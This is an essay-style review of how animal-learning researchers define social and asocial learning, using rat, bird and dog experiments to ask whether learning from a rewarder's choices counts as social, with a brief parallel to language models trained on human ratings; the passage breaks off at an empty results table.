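# Social and Asocial Learning, and Where Reward from Human Raters Belongs

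## How animal researchers define social and asocial learning

Researchers who study animal behaviour call learning from other animals social learning. For example, a rat can come to prefer a food because it smelled that food on another rat's breath. Learning by oneself, as when a rat finds out by nibbling which foods agree with it, is called asocial learning, or individual learning in the older phrase. Psychologists have studied social learning since the 1890s, when Edward Thorndike began testing whether cats, dogs and monkeys could learn an act by watching it.

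Most examples of learning are easy to classify as social or asocial, but learning from rewards that another individual gives is harder to classify. When a person trains a dog with biscuits, the dog learns by trial and error, much as it would alone, but the person decides which attempts to reward. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are in a comparable position when developers train them on people's judgements of their answers. Whether such learning counts as social depends on the definition, and the definitions in use differ more than their similar wording suggests.

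### Learning as a change that shows up later

Animal researchers share a general notion of learning. In *Social Learning in Animals*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (1994) follows the learning theorist Robert Rescorla in saying that learning occurs when a specific experience at one time (t₁) causes a change in the animal that an investigator can detect in its behaviour at a later time (t₂). A dog that runs to the door because another dog is running there has changed its behaviour, but it may have learned nothing, because learning requires some difference to last until a later occasion.

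Learning theorists then sort cases by the kind of experience the animal has at t₁. Heyes illustrates the kinds with a frog among reeds. The frog may hear only a rustle, which is a single stimulus. It may hear a rustle and then see a predator arrive, which is a relationship between two stimuli, and learning from it is Pavlovian conditioning. Or it may hop to another place and find food there, which is a relationship between the animal's action and the stimulus that follows, which theorists call the reinforcer.

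The frog's hop can lead to operant conditioning. If hopping to a certain spot brings prey, the frog will tend to hop there more often or more vigorously. If it brings a predator, the frog will tend to hop there less. The same rule applies when a response prevents a consequence. A response that cancels an expected meal declines, and one that keeps a predator away grows stronger. The classification depends only on how the response relates to its consequence and whether the animal likes that consequence.

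This account does not mention where the prey comes from. Heyes lists operant conditioning (which she mostly calls "instrumental") as a category of asocial learning, although in a laboratory a person has usually arranged for the food to appear. The frog's experience has the same form whether a pond or a person supplies the fly. Asocial learning theory does not include that person, so the question of the dog trainer does not arise until we turn to the definitions of social learning.

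### Influenced, facilitated, biased

Heyes defines social learning as learning "influenced by observation of, or interaction with, another animal" or its products. She follows earlier definitions by Hilary Box (1984) and Bennett Galef (1988), and adds that the other animal is typically, though not necessarily, of the learner's own species. All other learning is asocial. She preferred "asocial" to "individual" because individuals do the learning in both cases.

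Including another animal's products in the definition widens it considerably. Rats prefer food that other rats have scent-marked, so a rat can learn socially without ever meeting the animal it learns from. Rachel Kendal, in *Social Learning and Teaching Overview*, describes wild British birds that learned to open milk bottles and drink the cream. Bottles that other birds had already opened seem to have drawn their attention, and they then worked out how to peck bottles open for themselves.

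The definition includes "interaction with" as well as "observation of", so the learner need not watch anybody do anything. The learning only has to be "influenced" in one of these ways, so training an animal with biscuits easily meets the definition.

William Hoppitt and Kevin Laland's 2013 textbook on social learning kept this definition but changed the verb, so that social learning became learning that observation or interaction "facilitates" rather than influences. Taken strictly, the new definition excludes cases where company hinders learning. Heyes describes an experiment by Beauchamp and Kacelnik in which zebra finches could learn that a light signalled food. Some finches shared the chamber with a bird that already knew this and went to the food tray whenever the light came on. The others had a companion whose movements predicted nothing. Afterwards, the finches with the knowledgeable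 companion were *less* likely to approach the tray when the light came on, even when tested alone. Presumably they had learned to follow the companion instead of the light. The companion clearly influenced what these birds learned about the light, but it would be odd to say that it facilitated their learning.

The difference between "influenced" and "facilitated" may not matter much. Kendal quotes the definition with "facilitated" and credits it to Heyes's 1994 article, which uses "influenced", so at least some people in the field seem to treat the two words as equivalent. The choice doesn't affect the dog trainer example, since biscuits both influence and facilitate the dog's learning.

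Galef's later encyclopedia chapter, *Social Learning in Animals* (2006), has a different emphasis. It treats social learning as a general term for several processes through which social interactions "bias what individuals learn", so the individual does the learning. One example is local enhancement, in which an animal going about its normal activities draws others' attention to part of the environment, which they then deal with themselves. Another is teaching, in which a model changes its behaviour to make learning easier for naive individuals.

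Social learning can involve a lot of trial and error, as local enhancement shows. Zentall and Levine gave thirsty rats a lever that delivered water. Rats that had earlier watched another rat press the lever learned to press it in fewer trials than rats that had not. Heyes thinks the demonstrator (the animal whose behaviour the learner sees) probably only drew the observers' attention to the lever, and that they probably would not have kept pressing it without the water. Researchers still count this as social learning, so a dog's learning from a trainer isn't asocial merely because the dog tries things out and gets rewards.

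Galef counts teaching as a process of social learning, but Heyes later excluded it. In 2012, *What's Social About Social Learning?* repeated the broad definition in a footnote but left out teaching, signalling and communication, because in these cases the demonstrator's behaviour is adapted or intended to communicate information to the observer. On Heyes's scheme, learning through language or other symbols is neither social nor asocial, and falls into a third, unnamed category.

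The exclusion is a stipulation that does not follow from the definition at the head of the same footnote, since a pupil obviously learns through interaction with another individual. Heyes presents it as common practice, which is partly true. Kendal observes that the umbrella term may cover teaching and explicit communication, but that people who work on nonhuman animals use it only for picking up information that others give off inadvertently. Reader (2016), in *Animal social learning*, also keeps to inadvertent cues and sets aside communication signals as evolved specialisations, although his opening examples of animals learning from others include meerkats that teach their pups to handle scorpions. But Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, in *Social Learning Strategies* (2018), call Heyes's usage narrower than the standard one. A researcher who says "social learning" may therefore be including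 the deliberate trainer, excluding him, or not considering him.

### Five criteria

These definitions, and the arguments about them, involve five separate questions that people tend to confuse with one another. The questions, or at least the material for them, come from the literature, but the labels below are this report's own.

Under the *contact criterion*, learning is social if another individual or its products influenced it. The criterion comes from Heyes's 1994 definition, which draws on Box and Galef. Hoppitt and Laland's version uses a different verb. "Products" needs to be read narrowly. A lever in a laboratory box is a human product in the ordinary sense, and if levers counted, hardly any laboratory learning would be asocial. Heyes's examples are scent marks and excavations, which are traces an animal leaves through its behavior, and it seems sensible to limit the term to such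 traces.

The *response criterion* classifies learning by who first performed the action that the learner acquires. It comes from Heyes's proposal to treat observational learning (seeing another animal act, and seeing what follows) as a form of response–reinforcer learning, like operant conditioning. In both, the animal learns how an act relates to its consequence, but in observational learning, she writes, it is "the demonstrator, not the learner, who makes the response". The trainer's dog makes the response itself, so it is an asocial learner by this criterion, although Heyes's broad definition, earlier in the same article, makes it a social one.

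She did not offer the distinction as a general test of social learning, and it would be a poor one because it would exclude much of local enhancement, where the learner finds its own way of dealing with whatever the other animal drew it to. Some cases also straddle the distinction because one party supplies the response and another supplies the reward. In what earlier researchers called copying, typically in birds that reproduce songs or human speech, the learner hears a model and produces fragments of the sound by chance, and a human listener rewards the fragments that match.

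Under the *persistence criterion*, a social influence counts as learning only if its effect remains when the other individual is gone. Heyes applies it to the scent-marking rats. If the rats eat more of the marked food while the marks are there, but later show no preference between the foods without marks, then the marks influenced them temporarily and they learned nothing about the foods. The criterion again depends on the gap between t₁ and t₂, and it does not distinguish social from asocial learning. It needs care when applied to rewards, because any rewarded habit tends to fade once the rewards stop. A trained dog that stops performing after a week without biscuits had still learned something, so the most informative test is how it behaves the first time the trainer is absent.

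The *source criterion* is whether what an animal learns depends on what another individual knows or prefers. Nobody states it in quite this form, but Heyes comes closest in 2012. Citing the philosopher Kim Sterelny, she concludes that at the descriptive level social learning is "defined by its channel", meaning that another individual helps supply the information the learner acquires. Galef expresses a similar idea when he remarks on interactions that bias what individuals learn. If another individual supplies the information, the learner should learn something different when that individual has different knowledge or tastes, and an experimenter can test this. The source criterion therefore distinguishes a companion that supplies information from one whose mere presence makes an animal bold enough to explore, while the contact criterion groups them together. The second companion influences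 the animal's learning, but what the animal discovers does not depend on what the companion knows.

Finally, the *teaching criterion* is whether the other individual's behaviour is intended, or adapted by evolution, to make the learner learn. It comes from Heyes's footnote, though her wording is slightly narrower and concerns the communication of information. Galef uses much the same test to the opposite effect, counting a model that changes its behaviour for the benefit of naive individuals as one source of social learning. Biologists looking for teaching in wild animals commonly use Caro and Hauser's 1992 definition, which does not refer to intentions. Some of them also recognise a related category, coaching, in which one animal encourages or discourages what another does.

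### A dog and a bell

An invented case shows how the criteria can lead to different classifications. A bell on a rope hangs beside a garden door, and pulling the rope also opens the latch. A dog learns to ring the bell, which it might have done in any of four ways.

Suppose a dog has learned to pull a rope that opens a door. It may have tugged the rope in passing while alone, found the door open, and tugged again the next day. It may have watched an older dog pull the rope and go out. Or, with the latch disconnected, a handler (a person who trains an animal by controlling its rewards) may have given the dog a biscuit for looking at the rope, later only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it, a procedure trainers call shaping. Or someone may have said "pull the rope when you want to go out" to a dog that, unlike real ones, understands the sentence. Suppose that in each case the dog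 pulls the rope the following day with nobody else in the house.

| How the dog learned | Contact: did another individual influence it? | Response: who first performed the action? | Persistence: does the effect remain with the other gone? | Source: does what it learned depend on the other's knowledge or preferences? | Teaching: did the other act so that it would learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
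| Alone | No | The dog | No other involved | No | No |
| Watching another dog | Yes | The other dog | Yes | Yes, knowledge | No |
| A handler's rewards | Yes | The dog | Yes | Yes, preferences | Yes |
| A spoken instruction | Yes | The dog | Yes | Yes, knowledge | Yes |

The handler's dog matches the solitary dog only on who first performed the action. On every other question, it matches the dogs that learned from others. The source column is perhaps the most important. The solitary dog learned to pull the rope because of how the latch works, while the handler's dog learned to pull it because the handler wanted it to. A handler who wanted something else could have used the same biscuits to teach the dog to bark at the rope or leave it alone.

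Under the broad definitions of Heyes in 1994 and Galef in 2006, the solitary dog learns asocially and the dogs in the other three stories learn socially. Under Heyes's 2012 footnote, the dog that watched is still a social learner, but the dog that understood the sentence is neither social nor asocial. It is hard to say how the footnote would classify the handler's dog, since Heyes does not discuss handlers there. A biscuit does carry information about what the handler wants, and if that is enough to make it a communication, the trained dog is also neither social nor asocial. If communication requires some kind of signal, a biscuit probably does not qualify, and the trained dog is a social learner because the handler clearly influenced it. Only the response criterion makes the trained dog an asocial learner. Used alone, that criterion would also classify the dog that was told in plain words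 what to do as an asocial learner, which is a good reason to combine it with another criterion.

The table's five criteria also miss a clear difference between the dogs in the last two rows, which match almost cell for cell. The instructed dog received the answer before it did anything, while the handler's dog received nothing until it did something and had to find the answer by producing it. This difference is why so many people think of clicker training as "conditioning" before they think of it as "social".

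### One learning mechanism or several

Heyes has argued for most of her career that social and asocial learning use the same mechanisms. On her view, finding out which mechanism the handler's dog is using won't show which kind of learning it is doing.

In 1994 Cecilia Heyes paired types of social learning with types of asocial learning. She hypothesized that stimulus enhancement, in which an animal's activity exposes an observer to an object, corresponds to learning from a single stimulus. She matched observational conditioning with Pavlovian conditioning, and observational learning with operant conditioning. The standard example of observational conditioning is laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that came to fear snakes after watching a wild-born monkey react to one with fear. By 2012 she was defending the stronger claim that both social and asocial learning happen through associative mechanisms,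 which store information by forming excitatory or inhibitory links between an animal's representations of events.

Part of Heyes's evidence is that the two abilities are correlated. If social learning had evolved as a separate mechanism, a species good at it should be no more likely than any other to be good at asocial learning. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland estimated both abilities for 62 primate species from papers published between 1925 and 2000 in four primate journals. They found a strong positive correlation, even after controlling for body mass, brain volume, ancestry and the amount of research on each species. Heyes grants that a correlation across species could reflect either a single shared mechanism or two mechanisms that evolve together. To distinguish between these explanations, she looks at differences among individuals of one species. Male zebra finches learn their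 songs by listening to other males, and those with more elements in their song phrases needed fewer trials to learn how to flip the lid off a food well. Pigeons that quickly learned from another pigeon how to unstopper a test tube were also quick to work out, unaided, how to get into a seed box.

Some solitary animals also learn by watching others. An octopus that has watched another octopus attack one of two differently coloured objects is more likely to attack that object itself, and red-footed tortoises have done well in a comparable test. Some argue that because octopuses have little contact with each other in the wild, they would have had little opportunity to evolve mechanisms specifically for social learning.

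Heyes also looks for what she calls footprints of associative learning. One is overshadowing, where an animal learns less about a cue when a second cue accompanies it. Another is blocking, where earlier experience with the second cue increases this interference. Galef and Durlach looked for both in rats that acquire food preferences from the breath of other rats. They found neither, and suspected that one prior exposure had been too few. In a doctoral thesis, Ray repeated the design with five exposures and found both. An experiment with people found another footprint. Volunteers practised closing a hand when they saw a hand open, and opening it when they saw one close. All received the same number of these pairings, but half also made the movements on extra trials without seeing a hand, which weakened the link between sight and movement. That half learned significantly less, as associative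 theory predicts.

In Heyes's view, only the input to social learning is distinctively social. She compares learning to eating. Grasping and chewing supply the food, and digestion breaks it down in the same way wherever it came from. Pinyon jays, a sociable species, learned to uncover food better by watching another bird than by their own efforts, while the less sociable Clark's nutcrackers did equally well either way. Heyes suggests that the jays see other birds better, attend to them more closely, or are keener to follow what they do, and that they store what they learn in the ordinary way.

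Kendal and colleagues accept that social learning relies partly on associative processes but deny that it relies only on them. They first object that Heyes's definition leaves out language and teaching, which they think depend on specialist mechanisms, and so excludes the cases most likely to count against her view. This objection seems fair, but it doesn't affect her argument about the remaining cases.

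The critics reply to the primate survey that separate capacities could have evolved together, and that an imperfect correlation leaves room for specialisation in social learning. Laland is an author of both the survey and the reply. Heyes had anticipated the point about joint evolution and relied instead on comparisons within species, but that evidence is also mixed. Experiments with sparrows and marmosets have found a negative relationship between the two kinds of learning, while the relationship is positive in humans and some birds. The critics have a sound argument about solitary animals. Even an animal that lives alone meets mates, broodmates and territorial neighbours, and can learn from other species, so selection could have acted on its social learning in all of these situations.

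Kendal and colleagues also cite experiments in which bumblebees learned differently from social cues than from inanimate ones, and "ghost controls", in which the apparatus moves as though an invisible demonstrator were working it. These seem to be weaker objections, because Heyes's account predicts the difference if other animals simply hold an observer's attention better than moving levers do. A more relevant study found that children, chimpanzees and gorillas remembered events better when an animate model was involved. Kendal and colleagues attribute this to deeper encoding as well as closer attention. If they are right, the study bears on the part of the process that Heyes says is never social. They conclude only that, language and teaching aside, it "remains unknown" whether the two kinds of learning rely entirely on the same mechanisms.

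Reader, reviewing the dispute two years earlier, expected general learning processes to explain much of the variation in social learning. He also expected some evolved specialisations, quite possibly in the input systems. He warned that an untested associative explanation is no better than an untested evolutionary one.

In the bell example, one dog found the rope alone, a handler trained the second, and the third watched another dog pull it. On Heyes's view, all three have learned the same sort of link between pulling the rope and something good. Someone who inspected their brains and found the same kind of associative link in each still could not tell which dog had met a handler, because the dogs differ in where their experience came from. So "this is only operant conditioning" does not imply "this is asocial". Operant conditioning is a relationship between a response and a consequence,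 and the term does not specify who, if anyone, arranged the consequence.

If Heyes is wrong, differences in mechanism might help classify some cases. A special process for learning by observation, for example, would distinguish the dog that watched from the solitary one. It would do little to classify the handler's dog, which never saw anyone pull a rope. To find out whether dogs learn in a special way from a person's rewards, researchers would have to compare biscuits from a hand with identical biscuits from a machine, and even then attention might explain any difference. Reader cautions more generally that researchers define social learning by its outcome, not the underlying process, so there is no reason to expect categories and mechanisms to correspond one to one.

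### Galef's complaint about agreed definitions

Galef did as much as anyone to give the field its vocabulary, but he later argued in *Imitation and local enhancement* (2013) that it had needlessly restricted research. He granted that shared terms had also helped researchers communicate and contributed to decades of progress.

Galef thinks that research on how behaviour spreads between animals has been too narrow because of Thorndike, who defined imitation as "learning to do an act from seeing it done". He also suspects that researchers have mistaken labelling supposedly simpler processes, such as local enhancement, stimulus enhancement and social facilitation, for understanding them. In his view, researchers know essentially nothing about what stimuli control these processes, how they develop, how they evolved, or what goes on in the body when they occur.

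Heyes had made a similar complaint in 1994. She thought that defining imitation as a goal-directed process had made it nearly impossible to identify a clear example and had given the false impression that researchers already knew how imitation worked. Kendal traces the problem to the early classifications, which began as lists of everything a researcher had to rule out before claiming "true" imitation. As a result, few people paid much attention to telling the other processes apart until recently.

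Thorndike's phrase may also help explain why these definitions fit the dog trainer awkwardly. It describes a learner and somebody who does the act, but a dog trainer rewards the act without doing it. Researchers testing whether animals could imitate had good reason to keep trainers out of the experiment, or to treat them as part of the apparatus, and little reason to ask what kind of learning the trainers were producing.

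## Rats rewarded by people for following another rat

Neal Miller and John Dollard were behaviourists, psychologists who explain what animals do through stimuli, responses and rewards. Their *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941) argued that if the tendency to imitate is not an instinct, animals and people must learn it. They also believed that learning requires reward, so they tried to train rats to imitate by feeding them when they did.

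Miller and Dollard's rats learned to imitate gradually, over many rewarded trials, so their behaviour could be explained without crediting them with ideas. Adler (1955) recalls in *Some Factors of Observational Learning in Cats* that early psychologists had instead taken imitation as a clue to rational behaviour, because an animal that suddenly performed an act it had just seen seemed to have had an idea.

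### Following the leader

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a left alley and a right alley. Miller and Dollard let a rat watch another rat, the leader, enter one alley, then let the watching rat choose. It got food only if it chose the leader's alley. At first the rats had no marked tendency to follow or avoid the leader. Over repeated trials they came to follow it, and Miller and Dollard reported that the habit carried over to other situations.

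This habit is called matched-dependent behaviour because the follower's choice matches the leader's and depends on it. The leader is usually analysed as a discriminative stimulus, a cue that shows which response will be rewarded on a given occasion. The rats already knew how to turn left and right, and they learned to use the leader's turn as the cue for their own.

In *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, Zentall cites an experiment by Haruki and Tsuzuki (1967) in which rats learned to follow a trained leader to food with no other cue to guide them. He suggests that an ordinary cue might have worked as well. If a block of wood on a string or an arrow at the junction replaced the leader, he says, anyone would see a simple discriminative stimulus. Even if rats learned faster from a live leader, he adds, this might only mean that they notice live rats more. Zentall still lists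 the case under "simple social learning" because the learning happens in a social context. Heyes leaves it out of social learning altogether, although she acknowledges that researchers conventionally include it.

### Church's red light

Heyes's reason is that Miller and Dollard's rats showed the leader's influence only while the leader was there. On each trial a rat saw the leader turn and then turned the same way, and nobody tested what it had learned once the leader was gone. She thinks Miller and Dollard studied a condition that makes social learning more likely, since an animal that follows others will come across more of what they know.

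She does accept an experiment that Church published in 1957, which began in the same way. In the first stage, rats got food for entering the same arm of a T-maze as the leader and nothing for entering the other. In the second stage, Church kept rewarding them for following but added a red light in whichever arm the leader had entered. In the final stage he removed the leaders, and the rats continued to enter the arm with the red light.

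Heyes considers this social learning because the effect of following the leaders showed up after the leaders had gone. She classifies it as observational conditioning because the rats learned that two stimuli, the light and the food, went together, rather than learning a new response.

The case is less typical than her label suggests. In most observational conditioning, the observer watches something happen to another animal, as when a monkey sees another monkey take fright at a snake. But Church's rats walked into the lit alley and ate the food themselves. A rat on its own could have learned the same thing about the light by trying both alleys. The leader helped by bringing the rat to the right alley more reliably than guessing would have, which makes the experiment look a lot like local enhancement.

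Church's design also resembles the standard test for blocking. His rats already had a reliable cue to the food before the light appeared, so associative theory predicts that they should have learned less about the light than they would have without that cue. They still learned enough to choose by it. Heyes does not raise this point, but it isn't a serious problem for her, because blocking doesn't necessarily abolish learning. Measuring any blocking would require a comparison group that was trained with the light without first learning to follow.

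### Is the habit of following a lasting effect?

The following objection to Heyes's treatment of the first experiment is this report's own. She says the leader had no effect that outlasted its presence. But the whole training can be treated as one experience, and a trial a week later as the test. In that trial, a trained rat will follow a leader, while an untrained rat will have no particular inclination to. A specific experience has caused a difference that an investigator can detect later, which is how Heyes defines learning. A leader took part in every training trial, so the learning also seems to fit her broad definition of social learning.

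Heyes would surely agree that the rats learned something, since she writes that they "acquire a tendency" to follow. She tests for what remains when the other animal is absent, but a rat cannot show a habit of following when it has nobody to follow. Applied strictly, her test would exclude everything an animal learns about particular companions. For example, a dog that has learned to avoid a bad-tempered dog next door has plainly learned something lasting from their dealings, but it will show this only when the other dog is around.

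So the persistence criterion (whether the effect remains when the other individual is gone) does not seem to justify excluding Miller and Dollard's rats. Zentall's example of the block of wood is a better reason to exclude them. The rats learned something *about* the leader, that food lay wherever it went, but they probably learned nothing *from* it, because the food was there only because the experimenters put it there. A leader that knew nothing about the maze would have worked just as well, as long as the experimenters put the food where it went.

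Heyes doesn't discuss the experimenters as a possible social influence on the rats, but they chose the rule that the rats learned and could have chosen another. Heyes mentions experiments in which Hogan trained pigeons to attend either to a light of the same colour as the one another pigeon was pecking or to a light of a different colour. The other pigeon supplied the same kind of cue in both cases, but the experimenter wanted a different response in each, and the birds learned accordingly.

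Galef had proposed slightly different tests in *The social transmission of acquired behavior* (1975). The animals' behaviour must become more alike, the change must outlast their interaction, and social interaction must be sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour. Church's rats meet the requirement that the change should last, but sufficiency is a problem. The leader's company was not enough to make rats follow, and without following they would have had no special reason to end up beside the light. They also needed food, which people supplied, so social interaction was sufficient only if it includes interaction with the people.

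### Copying, and who judges the match

Copying also combines a demonstrator with a reward. In copying, a bird learns a song or a word because rewards strengthen the pieces it happens to produce. Heyes reports that Galef's 1988 glossary of the field's terms distinguishes copying from imitation, in which observing the demonstrator is enough.

In one version of the idea, a person supplies the reward. For example, an owner says "hello" to a parrot and hands over a seed whenever the parrot's squawk comes a little closer to the word. In another version, the bird finds making a matching sound rewarding in itself. Heyes points out that in the first version only the owner has to hear how similar the sounds are, whereas in the second the bird has to be sensitive to the similarity.

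If a parrot produces the pieces of "hello" purely by chance, it could learn the word from the same seeds without ever hearing it, as long as its owner had the word in mind. The word would then guide only the owner's rewards, and the procedure would be shaping with a spoken target. If hearing the word makes the parrot more likely to produce the right sounds, the word also influences the parrot directly. An experimenter could test this by giving the same rewards to parrots that hear the word and parrots that don't. In the maze, by contrast, a rat that could not perceive the leader could have chosen the right alley only by luck.

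Real parrots fit the version with the seeds rather badly, because they apparently reproduce human speech even when nobody rewards the person's words or the parrot's. Theorists have proposed an intrinsic reward to explain this, but Heyes says researchers have barely tested these theories.

Miller and Dollard gave a tentative account of how such a reward could arise in a hypothetical baby. A mother talks while she feeds her child, so the sound of a voice becomes rewarding. The child's own babble resembles her voice and takes on some of that value, so the child babbles more. If the same sound comes many times without food, its value fades and the child moves on to another. Miller and Dollard preferred this account to an earlier theory by Holt, in which hearing a sound while making it is enough to link the two, because a child who learned that way would never have a reason to stop. They predicted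 that children whose carers talk to them while feeding them would babble more than children fed in silence.

In this account, the mother affects which sounds the child finds pleasant, and the child then learns by listening to itself, without anyone rewarding a good match. The term "copying" therefore covers both a bird that learns what its owner will reward and a child that learns what sounds like its mother. Galef's later complaint that researchers had mistaken labels for understanding seems to apply here.

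### Two cases where watching did the work

Galef, Manzig and Field (1986) let budgerigars watch another budgerigar use either its beak or its feet to remove a flat cover from a food dish. When the observers then got access to a dish and cover, they were more likely to use the body part they had seen used.

The comparison is good because both groups saw a bird open the same kind of dish. If watching had only drawn their attention to the cover, the two groups should have opened it in the same way. In Heyes's description, nobody rewards one method over the other, so selective reward by a person can't explain the difference either. She treats the study as one of the rare compelling demonstrations of imitation in animals. A follower of Miller and Dollard could reply that the birds had been learning a general habit of matching others all their lives, with food as the reward, but that would need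 separate evidence. Zentall and Chana Akins conclude from the literature that simple conditioning accounts of imitation, including Miller and Dollard's, are not enough.

Heyes, Jaldow and Dawson taught each rat to push a joystick in one direction for food. Each rat then watched another rat, which either sat passively beside a joystick, pushed it in the direction the observer had learned, or pushed it in the opposite direction. The pushing rats got no food. The observers could then push the joystick themselves, again without food. They made the push they had learned least often if they had seen a rat push in that direction, more often if they had seen a rat push in the opposite direction, and most often if they had seen a passive rat.

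The observers seem to have learned from another rat's failure that pushing no longer paid. Some of the effect may have been general, since even seeing unrewarded pushing in the wrong direction reduced their responses. But the two groups that saw pushing differed according to its direction, so the observers must have noticed which way the demonstrator pushed. This was social learning without copying, because the rats that saw their own action performed became less likely to perform it.

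A person can also give a rat food during a demonstration without rewarding it for matching the demonstrator. Zentall and Akins, in *Imitation in Animals*, describe an experiment by Del Russo (1971) in which rats that watched a demonstrator press a bar did not learn significantly faster than rats left to learn alone. Another group got food whenever the demonstrator did, and these rats pressed more readily. Zentall and Akins suggest that the food excited them or made them associate the box with eating, and that more active rats are more likely to bump into the bar. The food could not have taught the rats which action the experimenter wanted, since they got it regardless of what they did.

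Other early experimenters compared observation with shaping, to see whether rats learned to press a bar faster by watching a demonstrator than by being trained by a person. Zentall and Akins think this comparison is of little use for studying imitation, partly because a person's shaping is hard to describe precisely enough for someone else to repeat. They recommend comparing observers with rats that learn by trial and error on their own. Shaped rats have had help from a person, so they can't stand in for rats that learn without help.

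### What the person's reward contributes

When a handler rewards a learner for matching a model, the learning meets the contact criterion (whether another individual influenced it) through both the model and the handler. In these experiments, the teaching criterion applies only to the handler, because the leader rat was looking for its own food and had nothing to gain or lose from what the follower learned.

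The response criterion, which asks who first performed the action, gives a less obvious answer. A parrot's owner, acting as the model, says "hello" before the parrot does. In the maze the leader turned first on every trial, but the follower acquired a habit of following, and the leader had not been following anyone. The learner was therefore the first to perform the action the experimenters rewarded. Adding a model when a person trains an animal does not always make the animal's learning social by this criterion.

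The source criterion is whether what the learner acquires depends on what another individual knows or prefers. By this criterion, the experimenters matter more than the leader. The leader's turn determined which alley a rat entered on a particular trial, but the rat learned to follow because the experimenters chose to reward following. If they had rewarded the rats for going the other way, the rats would have learned to avoid the alley the leader entered.

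Neither Miller and Dollard's design nor Church's was meant to test whether the handler's influence persists, because both removed or varied things other than the people. The joystick experiment gives some indication. Its rats had learned to push because people fed them for pushing. When the food stopped, the rats that had watched a passive companion still pushed the way they had learned, more often than either of the other groups.

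## Dogs trained by clicker and dogs trained by demonstration

Miller and Dollard's rats had another animal to copy and a person who rewarded them. Dog trainers also use demonstration and reward. In clicker training, a person rewards the dog but doesn't show it what to do. In a newer method called "Do as I do", the person performs the action first and then rewards the dog for doing the same. Researchers who have compared the speed of the two methods call clicker training individual learning and "Do as I do" social learning, although a person runs both.

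### Shaping with a clicker

A clicker is a small device that makes a "click-clack" sound. The noise means nothing to a dog at first, so the trainer starts by pairing it with food. In *Can Dogs' Origins and Interactions with Humans Affect Their Accomplishments?*, a comparison of shelter dogs with pets, the trainers sounded the clicker ten times before the first lesson and gave the dog a meat snack after each click. This Pavlovian conditioning turns the click into a secondary reinforcer, something that works as a reward because it predicts food. Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016), in *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, report that their dogs needed only two or three presentations to treat the sound as a sign of food.

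The trainer then uses the click to build a new action. Chiandetti and colleagues wanted each dog to open a plastic bread box by pushing up its handle with the nose. Dogs are unlikely to do this on their own, so a trainer who waited for the whole action could wait a very long time. With shaping, she might first click when the dog walks up to the box. Once it does that readily, she clicks only when its nose touches the handle, then only when the handle moves, and finally only when the box is fully open. Each time she raises the standard, the dog has to try something slightly different to earn the next click.

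Chiandetti and colleagues found no benefit from the click, which in principle helps by marking the exact moment the dog got it right and by filling the gap before the food arrives. They shaped 51 dogs to open the bread box, 17 with a click and food, 17 with the word "Bravo" and food, and 17 with food alone. All the dogs learned to open it on eight attempts out of ten, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. The groups also did not differ significantly about a week later, when the dogs faced a slightly altered box and a quite different one.

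Chiandetti and colleagues are wary of concluding much from a lack of difference. They point out that the trainer had to bend to put down the food, and that her bending may have worked as a click for the dogs that heard no signal. But *The click is not the trick* describes another experiment in which puppies learning to stay got further with food alone than with a clicker, while puppies learning to wave did equally well either way. If the click adds little, the training must depend mainly on the food and on when the trainer decides to give it.

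### Teaching a dog to copy

"Do as I do" began as a test of whether apes can imitate. In *The 'Do as I Do' as a new method for studying imitation*, the ethologists Fugazza and Miklósi trace it to a 1952 study of a chimpanzee that Hayes and Hayes raised at home. Topál and colleagues first tried it on a dog in 2006, and Fugazza later introduced it to dog trainers.

The animal must already know a few actions. The trainer performs one of them, says "Do it!", and rewards the animal if it does the same. *Did we find a copycat?*, a study of a cat whose owner trains dogs professionally, describes the usual sequence. The cat learned to match three familiar actions, and then three more. After that, the owner could perform a new action and say "Do it!" to ask the cat to copy it. An animal that had practised only three actions might have memorised three pairs, such as "she spins, I spin". Practice with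 more actions presumably encourages it to treat the command as a general rule to copy the trainer.

Topál and colleagues' dog, Philip, was a four-year-old Belgian shepherd who worked as an assistance dog. *Dog as a model for studying conspecific and heterospecific social learning* (Kubinyi, Pongrácz and Miklósi, 2009) reports that he learned nine actions in 191 trials over ten weekly 20-minute sessions. Some actions, such as carrying an object to his owner, were easy to compare with the human version, but others were harder. When the demonstrator jumped with both feet, for example, Philip was supposed to stand on his hind legs, and he could find out that this counted as a match only by trying it and being rewarded. His trainer both provided the model and judged the match, like the parrot's owner who says "hello" and hands over seeds.

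Once Philip had learned the rule, he could do things that nobody had shaped. His owner moved a bottle from one of six places to another and said "Do it!", and Philip reproduced the move more often than chance. Fugazza and Miklósi later showed each dog two different actions on the same object, and the dogs changed their behavior to match what they had just seen, which attraction to the object could not explain. In another test, the person who gave the command did not know which action the dog had seen, so the dogs could not have been reading hints from them.

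Reward in the early lessons also seems to determine what rule the dogs learn. Fugazza and Miklósi note that dogs without practice in waiting fail to imitate after even a very short delay, probably because they have learned to match whatever they saw immediately before the command. Dogs with this practice can imitate after ten minutes, and some after 24 hours. Tennie and colleagues found no sign of copying in dogs that watched a person reward another dog for various body movements. Fugazza and Miklósi suspect that the dogs did not realise they were supposed to copy.

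Dogs can still learn from a demonstration without this preparation. Kubinyi and colleagues describe a box that released a ball when a dog pushed a lever. Dogs left to themselves shook and scratched the box and pushed the lever only by accident. After watching their owners push it ten times, dogs clearly preferred to use the lever, even when no ball had come out during the demonstration. So dogs probably already have the ability to learn by watching, and rewarded matching gives the trainer a reliable way to use it.

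### The two methods against the clock

Fugazza and Miklósi's *Social learning in dog training* (2015) followed up a comparison they had published in 2014. In the earlier study, owners had 15 minutes to get a single correct performance from their dogs. On complex tasks, such as closing a drawer or opening a locker and picking up the item inside, owners who used "Do as I do" succeeded faster than owners who used a clicker. On simple tasks, such as ringing a bell or knocking over a bottle, the methods did not differ significantly.

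In the 2015 study, each of 38 owners tried to teach a dog two new actions in separate sessions, and the dog had to perform the action five times in a row within 30 minutes. One action was to slide open a cabinet door that was already slightly ajar, and the other was to jump, or at least raise both front paws off the ground. Twenty owners had passed an exam in "Do as I do" with their dogs. The other 18 were professional trainers who had studied clicker training and used it in their work. The clicker trainers were not allowed to lure their dogs or give them cues with voice or body. The "Do as I do" owners could repeat the demonstration as often as they liked and reward the dog with praise, petting or food.

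Owners who succeeded with their second action then had ten minutes to attach a new word to it. The next day, they stood still with their eyes closed and said the word, first in a place where they had not trained the action and then where they had.

| Test | "Do as I do" | Clicker |
|---|---|---|
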